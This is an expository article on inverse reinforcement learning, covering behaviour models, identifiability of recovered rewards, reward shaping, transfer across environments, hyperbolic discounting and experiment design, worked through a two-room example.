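# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Recovering Rewards from Behaviour in Discrete and Continuous Domains

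## The problem and the models of behaviour it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out from an agent's recorded behaviour which reward it is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each situation or action) and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is already recorded, such as a driver joining a motorway, a pilot flying a model helicopter or a shopper redeeming coupons, and the task is to find a reward function under which those choices make sense. Much of the literature calls the observed agent the expert, but "demonstrator" is more neutral, since the person, animal or machine may not be especially good at the task.

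Besides a record of behaviour, the observer needs a description of the environment, because an action makes sense only in light of what it leads to. The observer also needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator turns a reward into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task roughly as follows: an unknown reward function has produced the observed behaviour through some behaviour model in some environment, and we want a reward function as close as possible to the unknown one. Many rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so the choice of model matters a good deal.

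The problem has origins in control theory, econometrics and machine learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked how to find every performance index (the quantity a controller is built to optimise) for which a given control law is optimal. He solved this for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. In econometrics, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) used ten years of monthly records from the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, to infer the costs that its maintenance superintendent, Harold Zurcher, weighed when deciding whether to replace an engine. A footnote in the paper calls this the "inverse" of the usual exercise in operations research, which is to derive the best replacement rule from a given objective. Stuart Russell introduced IRL to machine learning in 1998, partly, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*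 (Arora and Doshi, 2018), as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then stated the problem formally and presented three algorithms. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice, and its mathematics is nearly the same as that of IRL, although the vocabulary differs.

### What a recovered reward is for

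One reason to want a reward function is to make a machine act well, but rewards for real tasks are hard to write by hand. In Arora and Doshi's example of a car merging into congested traffic, a programmer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the neighbouring car and −1 for the opposite, then find that the distances to the cars in front and behind need their own terms and that all the terms need balancing. Demonstrations can replace much of that tuning. If the car merges safely, it hardly matters whether its reward resembles anything in the minds of the drivers it learned from. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give an algorithm that is guaranteed to produce behaviour scoring close to the expert's on the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

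The other reason is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data hold little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated people's preferences over cars from choices made under the high tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and cut emissions. A reward that reproduces every purchase but misstates why people made it could lead to the wrong conclusion about who is better off. Skalse and Abate write with this stricter use in mind, in which the reward must capture what people want as well as reproduce what they do.

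Reproducing behaviour does not require recovering a reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, takes recorded pairs of situations and actions and fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation. It does not assume that the actions serve any purpose. Economists make the same distinction between structural models, which look for preferences, and reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour.

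A small example shows why learning an agent's reward can be more useful than copying its actions. Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B, each with a "stay" button and a "switch" button that moves it to the other room. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in B and 0 for each step in A, so it tends to press "switch" in A and "stay" in B. If the two buttons then swapped effects, a machine that had copied the button presses would spend most of its time in A, while one that had learned the reward would only need to work out the new wiring. Russell argued, and Arora and Doshi repeat, that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward carries over. This holds only if the recovered reward was correct.

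### The setting in symbols

Nearly all of IRL describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the two rooms, the states are A and B, the actions are the buttons, the transitions are deterministic, and r is 1 in B and 0 in A whichever button the agent presses. Let γ be 0.9. A reward t steps away is then multiplied by 0.9 to the power t, so a reward seven steps away counts for a little under half as much as an immediate one.

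A policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy from then on. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible behaviour, which a star marks, the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′), with V⋆(s) = max_a Q⋆(s, a).

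Although V⋆ appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it, because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The two-room example can be solved by hand. An agent in B should stay, which earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so V⋆(B) = 10. An agent in A should switch, which earns nothing now and 10 from the next step, so V⋆(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. In A, "switch" is worth 9 and "stay" 8.1; in B, "stay" is worth 10 and "switch" 9.1. Pressing the wrong button once therefore reduces the total discounted reward by 0.9 in either room.

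One more quantity will be needed often. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action:

η^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

An optimal agent that starts in A puts a weight of 1 on switching in A and 9 on staying in B. The value of a policy is then just Σ η^π(s, a) r(s, a), here 1 × 0 + 9 × 1 = 9. Everything about the behaviour and the environment sits in η, everything about the reward in r, and the value is linear in each. (Some authors, among them Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, multiply η by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1.)

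Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Averaging such a reward over the possible next states gives one of the form r(s, a) with the same values, but Skalse and Abate warn that the two may no longer be equivalent if the environment's transition dynamics change.

The inverse problem removes r from this list and supplies behaviour instead, either as the whole policy, which is convenient for theory, or as a finite set of trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains this behaviour, assuming the observer sees the trajectories perfectly. The observer must at least know what the states and actions are. Whether the transition dynamics and the discount factor are also known varies by method.

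A further, easily overlooked assumption is that the demonstrator and the observer have the same beliefs about the transition dynamics. Economists call a version of this rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what leads to what are correct. Without this assumption, an observer who sees a traveller take what looks like the wrong road cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the traveller wants to go somewhere else or is mistaken about where the road leads. When the reward is known, beliefs can be inferred from behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the reward and used where the players served to infer what they believed about their chances.

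### Optimal and nearly optimal demonstrators

Most IRL algorithms use one of three behaviour models, none of which describes people accurately. The simplest assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so in every state it takes only actions with the highest Q⋆. An optimal agent in the two rooms always heads for B.

Under that model, a single press that leads to A has probability zero, so an observer who sees one must reject either the reward or the model. Rust faced this problem with the buses. If only mileage matters, the optimal rule is to replace an engine once the odometer passes a certain figure, but Zurcher replaced engines anywhere between about 82,000 and 387,000 miles. Optimal behaviour also reveals little about how much the demonstrator cares, since a reward of 0.01 for each step in B would produce the same button presses as a reward of 100.

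Boltzmann rationality softens the rule. The demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and better actions with more:

π(a | s) = exp(Q⋆(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q⋆(s, b)/α).

This is the softmax function applied to the ordinary Q-values, with temperature α. As α falls towards zero, the policy becomes optimal, and as α grows, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over the actions. (Many papers write β for 1/α, and some of them confusingly call β the temperature.) The log-odds of one action against another equal the difference between their Q-values divided by α.

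With a temperature of 1, the agent in the two rooms heads for B with log-odds of 0.9, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or 0.711, from either room. About 29 presses in a hundred lead to A. The behaviour now reflects the strength of the preference, since a reward of 2 for each step in B would raise the probability of heading there to 0.858. Strictly, the behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Doubling both leaves the probabilities unchanged, so setting the temperature to 1 is a choice of unit for the reward.

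A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is odd because it chooses noisily at every step but evaluates each action by Q⋆, which is the action's value if every later choice is optimal.

The maximum-causal-entropy model removes the oddity by putting the noise into the objective. The demonstrator maximises

E Σ_t γ^t [ r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t)) ],

where H(π(· | s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of the policy in state s, a measure of how random its choice there is. With two buttons the entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to press one of them and log 2, about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin. "Causal" refers to the restriction that each choice may depend only on what has happened so far. Skalse and Abate offer a justification for people with limited powers of calculation. Suppose one train route is direct and another, with several changes, is slightly faster so long as the traveller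 misses no connection. A perfect planner may take the faster route. Someone who expects to slip up now and then may well prefer the direct one, and the entropy term roughly captures that caution.

### The soft Bellman equation

To find the policy that maximises reward plus entropy, take one state and suppose for a moment that the values of all later states are settled. The agent must choose probabilities q_a that maximise Σ_a q_a Q(s, a) + α H(q). Setting the derivatives to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, makes each q_a proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Putting that answer back into the objective gives a maximum of α log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/α). The values therefore satisfy

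Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′), with V_soft(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α),

and the policy is π(a | s) = exp((Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))/α). This is a softmax again, over soft Q-values instead of ordinary ones.

The soft Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the maximum with the log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation that is never below the maximum and never more than α log n above it, where n is the number of actions. Kang shows that each pass of the soft equation shrinks errors by the factor γ, as with the ordinary equation, so it also has a single solution, and the maximum-causal-entropy policy is unique.

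From either room, the agent can be in A next, worth 0.9 V(A), or in B next, worth 0.9 V(B). With temperature 1, the log-sum-exp of these two values is the same number, L, in both rooms. Then V(A) = L and V(B) = 1 + L, so V(B) − V(A) = 1. The log-odds of heading for B are therefore 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent heads for B with probability 0.711.

That matches the Boltzmann figure because the example is symmetric. The soft values are 12.41 for A and 13.41 for B, both 3.41 above their ordinary values of 9 and 10, because each room offers the same pair of destinations and so the same scope for randomness. The models give different probabilities if room A has a second "switch" button. The extra button doesn't change the ordinary values, so a Boltzmann-rational agent in B still stays there with probability 0.711. Under maximum causal entropy, the button makes A more attractive, so the gap between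 the rooms' soft values falls from 1 to about 0.52 and the probability of staying in B drops to 0.615.

Taken literally, the entropy term means that the demonstrator has a taste for randomness. Econometricians derive the same equation without assuming this. They suppose that before each choice the demonstrator sees a private shock ε(a) for every action, representing a passing reason for or against it, and then takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Given the shocks, its choices are optimal and deterministic, but they look random to an observer who cannot see the shocks. Rust adopted this model after rejecting the usual approach of adding an error term to the optimal rule. A model in which Zurcher optimises and then strays from the optimum at random is inconsistent. Rust argued that the consistent way to interpret the error is as something the agent saw and the statistician did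 not.

The link to the soft Bellman equation comes from a property of the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−(x − δ))). If the shocks are independent draws from this distribution, with δ set to −0.577 so that their mean is zero, then the largest of the sums Q(s, a) + ε(a) has the expected value log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), and action a gives the largest sum with exactly the softmax probability. Substituting these into the ordinary Bellman equation yields the soft one at temperature 1. Kang sets out both derivations and proves that the same reward and discount factor give the same Q-values and policy under either account, so no amount of data on states and actions could be used to distinguish them. If the shocks have a nonzero mean, every value shifts by a constant and the policy stays the same.

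Rust's derivation also requires each new set of shocks to depend only on the current observed state, an assumption Rust himself calls strong. A reason that persists from one month to the next, such as Zurcher's distrust of a particular engine, would violate it. The spare button in room A also looks a little suspicious on this account. Its value comes from an extra independent draw, as though a second copy of the same switch gave the agent new reasons to press it.

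Rawat and Rust doubt that people have a taste for randomness, since it is not clear why people should care about the entropy of their own policy as well as what it brings them. They mention a third derivation, by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options before choosing. This also gives softmax choices, though the original version covers only a single decision. In reinforcement learning, the entropy term needs no psychological justification because it has the practical use of keeping the learning agent trying every action.

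The interpretation therefore matters little for making a machine act well, but a great deal for learning what someone wants. In the original two-room example, suppose the agent starts in A and heads for B with probability 0.711, and a helper then takes over the buttons and always heads for B. If the agent's presses towards A were slips, as Boltzmann rationality suggests, the agent was collecting 6.40 in discounted reward and the helper raises that to 9. If they were responses to shocks that the helper cannot see, the agent's own choices were worth 12.41, made up of the same 6.40 from time spent in B and 6.01 from pressing the button that suited it at the moment. In that case, the helper lowers the agent's total from 12.41 to 9.

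## What observed behaviour can and cannot determine

An observer with unlimited data and the right behaviour model would know the demonstrator's policy exactly. Even if the observer also knew the transition dynamics and the discount factor, more than one reward function would usually fit. This is called partial identification, and Rawat and Rust count it among the basic difficulties that econometrics and machine learning share. How much it matters depends on which reward functions remain and how the observer wants to use them.

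### What an optimal demonstrator reveals

Ng and Russell started with an optimal demonstrator and a reward R(s) that depends on the state alone. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the Bellman equation. In each state, the demonstrator's action must have the highest Q-value. All actions in a state earn the same R(s), so the comparison comes down to where they lead. The chosen action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, and P_a the matrix for taking action a in every state. The values of the states under the policy are (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, so the condition is

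(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each row of this is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The feasible reward set, meaning all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour fits the behaviour model, is therefore the set of solutions to these inequalities.

In the two rooms, an optimal agent always heads for B. Under that policy, V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). The only alternative in either room is to head for A, so both inequalities require V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R(B) ≥ R(A). Observing the optimal agent reveals nothing more about the rewards, however long the observation lasts.

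A constant reward passes this test, because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another degenerate solution, which rewards whatever action the demonstrator took in each state and gives zero for any other action. This works if the reward for the demonstrator's action is the same in every state, but the paper lets it vary between states, and the observed policy may then not be optimal. For example, if the reward for switching in A is more than about 2.1 times the reward for staying in B, the agent does better to move back and forth between the rooms and collect the larger reward every other step.

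That second answer needs a reward that depends on the action. Allowing this gives the two rooms four unknown numbers, with only two inequalities to restrain them:

r(A, stay) ≤ 0.1 r(A, switch) + 0.9 r(B, stay),

r(B, switch) + 0.9 r(A, switch) ≤ 1.9 r(B, stay).

Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

The inequalities are easy to check but reveal little about what the feasible rewards have in common. It helps to ask which changes to the true reward would leave the behaviour unchanged.

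One such change is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a, s′) with

r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same potential on leaving, with the factor γ making the two equal after discounting. This leaves only −Φ(s), where s is the state in which the trajectory began. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them do not change. The same holds for soft Q-values, so shaping leaves optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies unchanged. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

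In the two rooms, let Φ be 0 in A and 1 in B. The original reward is 1 for each step that begins in B. The shaped reward is 0.9 for each press that leads to B, from either room, and 0 for a press that leads to A. The agent thus receives the reward for a step in B one step early, already discounted. Shaping can move reward from a goal to the steps that lead there, which is one way an observer can mistake a means for an end.

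The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace shaping to B. F. Skinner, who wrote in 1938 about guiding animals to complex behaviour through simple steps, and credit Porteus with a result much like the modern one in 1975. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) added a partial converse, showing that shaping is the only change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, that is sure to preserve optimal policies when nothing else is known about the environment.

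An observer who does know the environment must allow for further changes to the reward. Redistribution over next states can change r(s, a, s′) as long as its average over s′ stays the same for each state and action. Suppose a button leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 0 for both outcomes has the same average as a reward of 10 for one and −10 for the other, so an agent that maximises expected reward will treat them alike. Rewards for impossible events can take any value. Pressing "stay" in A never leads to B, so the reward for pressing "stay" in A and arriving in B could be a million.

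Optimality-preserving transformations are broader still. A reward r₂ differs from r₁ by such a transformation if there is some function ψ of the state for which

Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when action a is optimal under r₁. In other words, one may invent any value function ψ, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they achieve it, and then make every other action worse by any amount. With ψ equal to zero in both rooms, for instance, heading for B could pay 0, staying in A could cost 1 and leaving B could cost 10. An optimal agent would still always head for B.

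### How much each behaviour model settles

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that these changes account for all the ambiguity, and Skalse and Abate collect the results. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum-causal-entropy policy, at a known temperature, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. If the demonstrator is optimal, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation.

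In practice, the difference affects how well the recovered reward compares policies other than the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive constant. Either noisy model therefore determines the whole ranking, even if the temperature is unknown, since a wrong temperature only rescales the reward.

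An optimal demonstrator's behaviour determines which policy is best but generally not how the other policies rank. Suppose the agent starts in A. Under the true reward, always pressing "switch" is worth 4.74 and always pressing "stay" is worth 0. Under the altered reward above, which charges 1 for staying in A and 10 for leaving B, always pressing "switch" is worth −47.4 and always pressing "stay" is worth −10, so the order is reversed. This would matter if the reward were used to train a machine, because trained machines usually end up somewhat short of optimal. An optimal demonstrator always reveals the full ranking only in environments with a single state and two actions, where there is just one comparison to make.

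The noisy demonstrator reveals more because the frequency of its mistakes shows how much worse each inferior action is. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, which is unlikely when the demonstrator is a person.

The result for optimal demonstrators also assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Under that assumption, a constant reward does not fit an agent that always heads for B, because an agent with a constant reward would sometimes head for A. The constraint R(B) ≥ R(A) therefore becomes R(B) > R(A). If the demonstrator may instead break ties as it likes, the constant reward remains in the feasible set. The recovered reward might then fail to identify even the best policy, since every policy is optimal under a constant reward.

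So far the observer has known the whole policy, but recorded trajectories, even an unlimited number of them, cover only the states that the demonstrator visits. This loses little information if the demonstrator is noisy, because it eventually takes every action. Skalse and colleagues find that the only added ambiguity in this case is in the rewards of unreachable transitions. An optimal demonstrator, however, may avoid large parts of the environment. If the agent starts in B, it never enters A, so the observer cannot know whether it would return to B if placed in A. Leaving A might carry a penalty that would make it stay. The rewards in A are still partly constrained, because they must not make A attractive enough to draw the agent out of B.

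### A reward that only copies behaviour

For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, there is a simple formula for every reward that fits. The policy satisfies α log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). Replacing the soft Q-value with its definition and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v is the soft value function. The observer knows π, P, γ and α, but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that any v will do. To see why, choose v freely, define r by the formula and put both into the soft Bellman equation. The sum inside the logarithm becomes exp(v(s)/α) times the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1. So v satisfies the equation, and since the equation has only one solution, v is the soft value function for that reward.

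With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Behaviour shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward α log π(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. In the two rooms, with temperature 1, the button that leads to B gets log 0.711 = −0.341, and the other button gets log 0.289 = −1.241. An agent that maximises this reward plus entropy behaves exactly like the original. (The same numbers work here for a Boltzmann-rational agent. In general, that model needs a small correction, which subtracts from each log-probability the largest one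 in the same state.)

This look-alike reward records which buttons the agent tends to press, not which room it prefers. If the buttons swap effects, an agent with the true reward still heads for B with probability 0.711. An agent with the look-alike reward still presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B with probability 0.711, but those buttons now lead to A, so it heads for B with probability 0.289.

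If the reward is the log-policy, v = 0 solves the soft Bellman equation for any transition dynamics and discount factor, so the agent would press each button as often as before even if the buttons were rewired. Such a reward is behavioural cloning in another form. An observer could run an IRL algorithm, obtain a perfect fit, and learn no more than a direct copy of the policy would have provided.

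The look-alike fails because it stores its numbers by state and action, (s, a). The same numbers result from shaping the true reward with the soft values of the two rooms as the potential Φ. Written on (s, a, s′), the shaped reward is −0.341 for any transition into B and −1.241 for any transition into A, whichever button causes it. After the swap, this version still gives 0.9 more for entering B than for entering A, and the agent goes to B with probability 0.711. Written on (s, a), the numbers are attached to the buttons instead. Converting from (s, a, s′) to (s, a) averages Φ(s′) over the next states that each button led to before the swap, so the resulting reward depends on the old wiring.

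Skalse and Abate show that two rewards give the same preferences over all gambles between trajectories from a given state exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive rescaling. Shaping defined on transitions is therefore harmless under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

### Taking a reward to a new environment

Under the noisy models, every reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour ranks policies correctly in the environment where the demonstrator acted. The remaining ambiguity therefore does no harm there, but it matters when the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so rules fitted to past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Predicting those effects requires the reward people are pursuing, and another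 reward that fits their past behaviour may not be enough.

Skalse and colleagues prove a limit on any method that cannot detect redistribution over next states, which includes all methods based on the three standard behaviour models. If the environment changes, then for any choice of numbers for the state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and has those numbers as its expected values in the new environment. The swapped buttons are an extreme case because every transition that is possible after the swap was impossible before it, so an observer who defines rewards on (s, a, s′) has no evidence about the rewards for these transitions.

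Skalse and Abate extend this to small changes. If the dynamics differ even slightly in a single state, some pair of rewards that fit the same behaviour disagree as much as two rewards can in the new environment, measured by how differently they rank policies. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions don't affect which states it reaches.

Their example for the dynamics is a grid in which the agent can move in four directions. In the old environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land on the square to the right, the one above that or the one below it. One reward gives 1 for each of those three squares. Another could give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the other two. Both average 1 for trying to go right, and with matching negative values on the left they produce the same behaviour.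 Once the floor is dry, an agent that tries to go right always lands directly to the right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

A reward that reproduces an agent's behaviour at one discount factor may not do so at another. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or make a detour through another state, and we add 900 to the reward for entering the detour and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, and behaviour stays the same. At 0.89 they favour the detour by 10, which could easily outweigh the original advantage of going straight. The two-room look-alike has this weakness even when written on transitions. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the true reward predicts that the agent will head for B with probability 0.622, but the look-alike still predicts 0.711.

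These theorems are worst-case results. Among the rewards that fit the behaviour, there is always one that transfers badly, so behaviour and a behaviour model cannot guarantee transfer by themselves. The true reward also fits, and it transfers perfectly. Whether an algorithm returns something close to the true reward depends on which of the fitting rewards it favours, which the theorems do not cover.

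The worst case also becomes less plausible as the change in the environment shrinks. With a discount factor of 0.899 instead of 0.89, the detour example would need bonuses and penalties ten times as large to produce the same surplus. The same arithmetic applies to small changes in the transition probabilities. An observer who has good reason to rule out huge rewards that almost cancel can worry less about a slightly different environment, but ruling them out doesn't help with a change as large as the swapped buttons.

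Restricting the form of the reward can also help. Skalse and Abate point out that if rewards may depend only on (s, a), they can't be redistributed over next states, and the theorem about changed dynamics does not apply. But this restriction isn't enough in the two-room example. The look-alike reward depends only on the state and the button, yet it fails completely, because shaping averaged over the old dynamics is still possible. A tighter restriction, such as allowing a reward for only one transition, rules out shaping too. Any restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it and the algorithm considers only rewards that do. Without a strict restriction, transfer will still probably succeed if the true reward is probably simple, the algorithm looks for simple rewards, and no two simple rewards fit the same behaviour but disagree in the new environment. Watching the same demonstrator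 in several environments also narrows the set of possible rewards.

### People who discount differently

All of these results assume that each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with a reward t steps away given the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what can be inferred about such people from their behaviour.

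Hyperbolic discounters add a difficulty because they change their minds. In the paper's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home at any point has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so joining and exercising looks better than going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

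One reward can then lead to three kinds of behaviour. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. They find that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. As before, the change lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, but the new reward has no simple formula, and the observer has to compute it backwards from the end of the episode. The exact ambiguity for resolute agents is still unknown.

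This ambiguity is a problem for anyone who wants to help such a person act more patiently. In the gym example, changing the reward for joining from −1 to 14, for exercising from −16 to −46, and for going home from the gym from 0 to −30 does not change the hyperbolic discounter's choices. The full plan is still worth 1 at the outset, joining and then going home is still worth −1, and at the gym going home still beats exercising by 1. But an adviser who applies an exponential discount factor of 0.9 should recommend joining and exercising under the original reward, where the plan is worth 8.9, and advise staying away under the altered reward, where it is worth −3.1.

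Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in nearly every environment of this kind. Whatever the true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the exponential discount factor equals the weight that the person gives to a delay of one step. In the gym example that factor would be 0.5, which discounts the future heavily. Even with a match at one step, the problem remains in some environments because the two ways of discounting diverge at longer delays.

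## Adding data or assumptions that narrow the possible rewards

In the two rooms, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour at temperature 1 differ, constants aside, only in one number, x. Each gives x for every step that begins in B, plus 0.9(1 − x) for every press of the button that leads to B ("switch" in A, "stay" in B). The true reward has x = 1 and rewards only being in B, while the look-alike has x = 0 and rewards only pressing the button that leads there. Any other x, positive or negative, fits equally well, because the log-odds of heading for B are 0.9(1 − x) + 0.9x, which is always 0.9. To find x, the observer needs either different data or an assumption about the reward.

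### More discount factors and more environments

Suppose the observer also sees the agent, or another agent with the same reward, act with a discount factor of 0.5. This lowers the value of the next room but not the reward for pressing a button, so the log-odds become 0.9(1 − x) + 0.5x. As noted earlier, the probability is then 0.622 under the true reward and 0.711 under the look-alike, so an observer who sees 0.622 knows that x is 1.

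Cao and colleagues prove a general version. A known policy and its value function together determine the reward, so two policies for the same reward give two expressions for it. Setting these equal gives nk linear equations, for n states and k actions, in 2n unknown values. The equations always leave an added constant undetermined, but if they determine everything else, the observer recovers the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an easy test. The reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 2n − 1. A similar test works for three or more experts.

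Passing the test guarantees recovery only when the policies are known exactly. Cao and colleagues point out that recovery from real data depends heavily on how strongly the equations amplify small errors. If the observer in the two-room example knows the behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 perfectly, a little over a hundred presses at a second discount factor of 0.5 would separate the true reward from the look-alike by two standard errors. With a second discount factor of 0.89, the predictions are 0.709 and 0.711, and the same confidence would take nearly 200,000 presses. Swapping the buttons instead gives predictions of 0.711 and 0.289, so twenty presses would usually be enough.

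A deadline can narrow the possible rewards, as a second discount factor can. An agent that knows its next press is the last, and that nothing depends on where it ends up, presses at random under the true reward but still heads for B with probability 0.711 under the look-alike. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour before a deadline determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward does not change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions allow sufficiently varied ways of dividing time among the states. The observer needs many episodes that end, rather than one long record.

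Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable, even up to a constant, if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, as the weather or the stock market might. Adding 5 to the agent's reward on sunny days changes none of its choices, because its actions don't affect the weather. The observer can still predict what the agent will do in the same climate, but can't tell whether it would give anything up to move somewhere sunnier.

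The main weakness of these methods is that they assume the reward stays the same while the conditions change. Two people who discount differently may well have different tastes too, and the observer must know both discount factors. Historical data also doesn't always include a second environment, as with the Danish car tax.

### Designing the experiment

An experimenter who can choose the agent's environments needs few of them to narrow down the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state, and an experimenter who can set any transition probabilities. Their procedure first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs off the states so that the agent can either stay in its current state or move to that state's partner, and its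 choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.

The experimenter then makes the best and worst states permanent. In every other state, one action keeps the agent there forever and the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. The experimenter raises p if the agent gambles and lowers it if the agent stays. The p at which the agent is indifferent between the two actions determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. These searches also run in all states at once, so the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε) for d states and an error of at most ε. Measuring a thousand states to within 0.01 would take fewer than thirty experiments.

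The recovered reward is unique up to scale and shift, neither of which changes what an optimal agent does. But the experimenter must be able to change the environment freely and see what the agent would do in every state. The agent must also understand each new environment perfectly and act optimally in it. Amin and Singh call this much control over the environment unrealistic.

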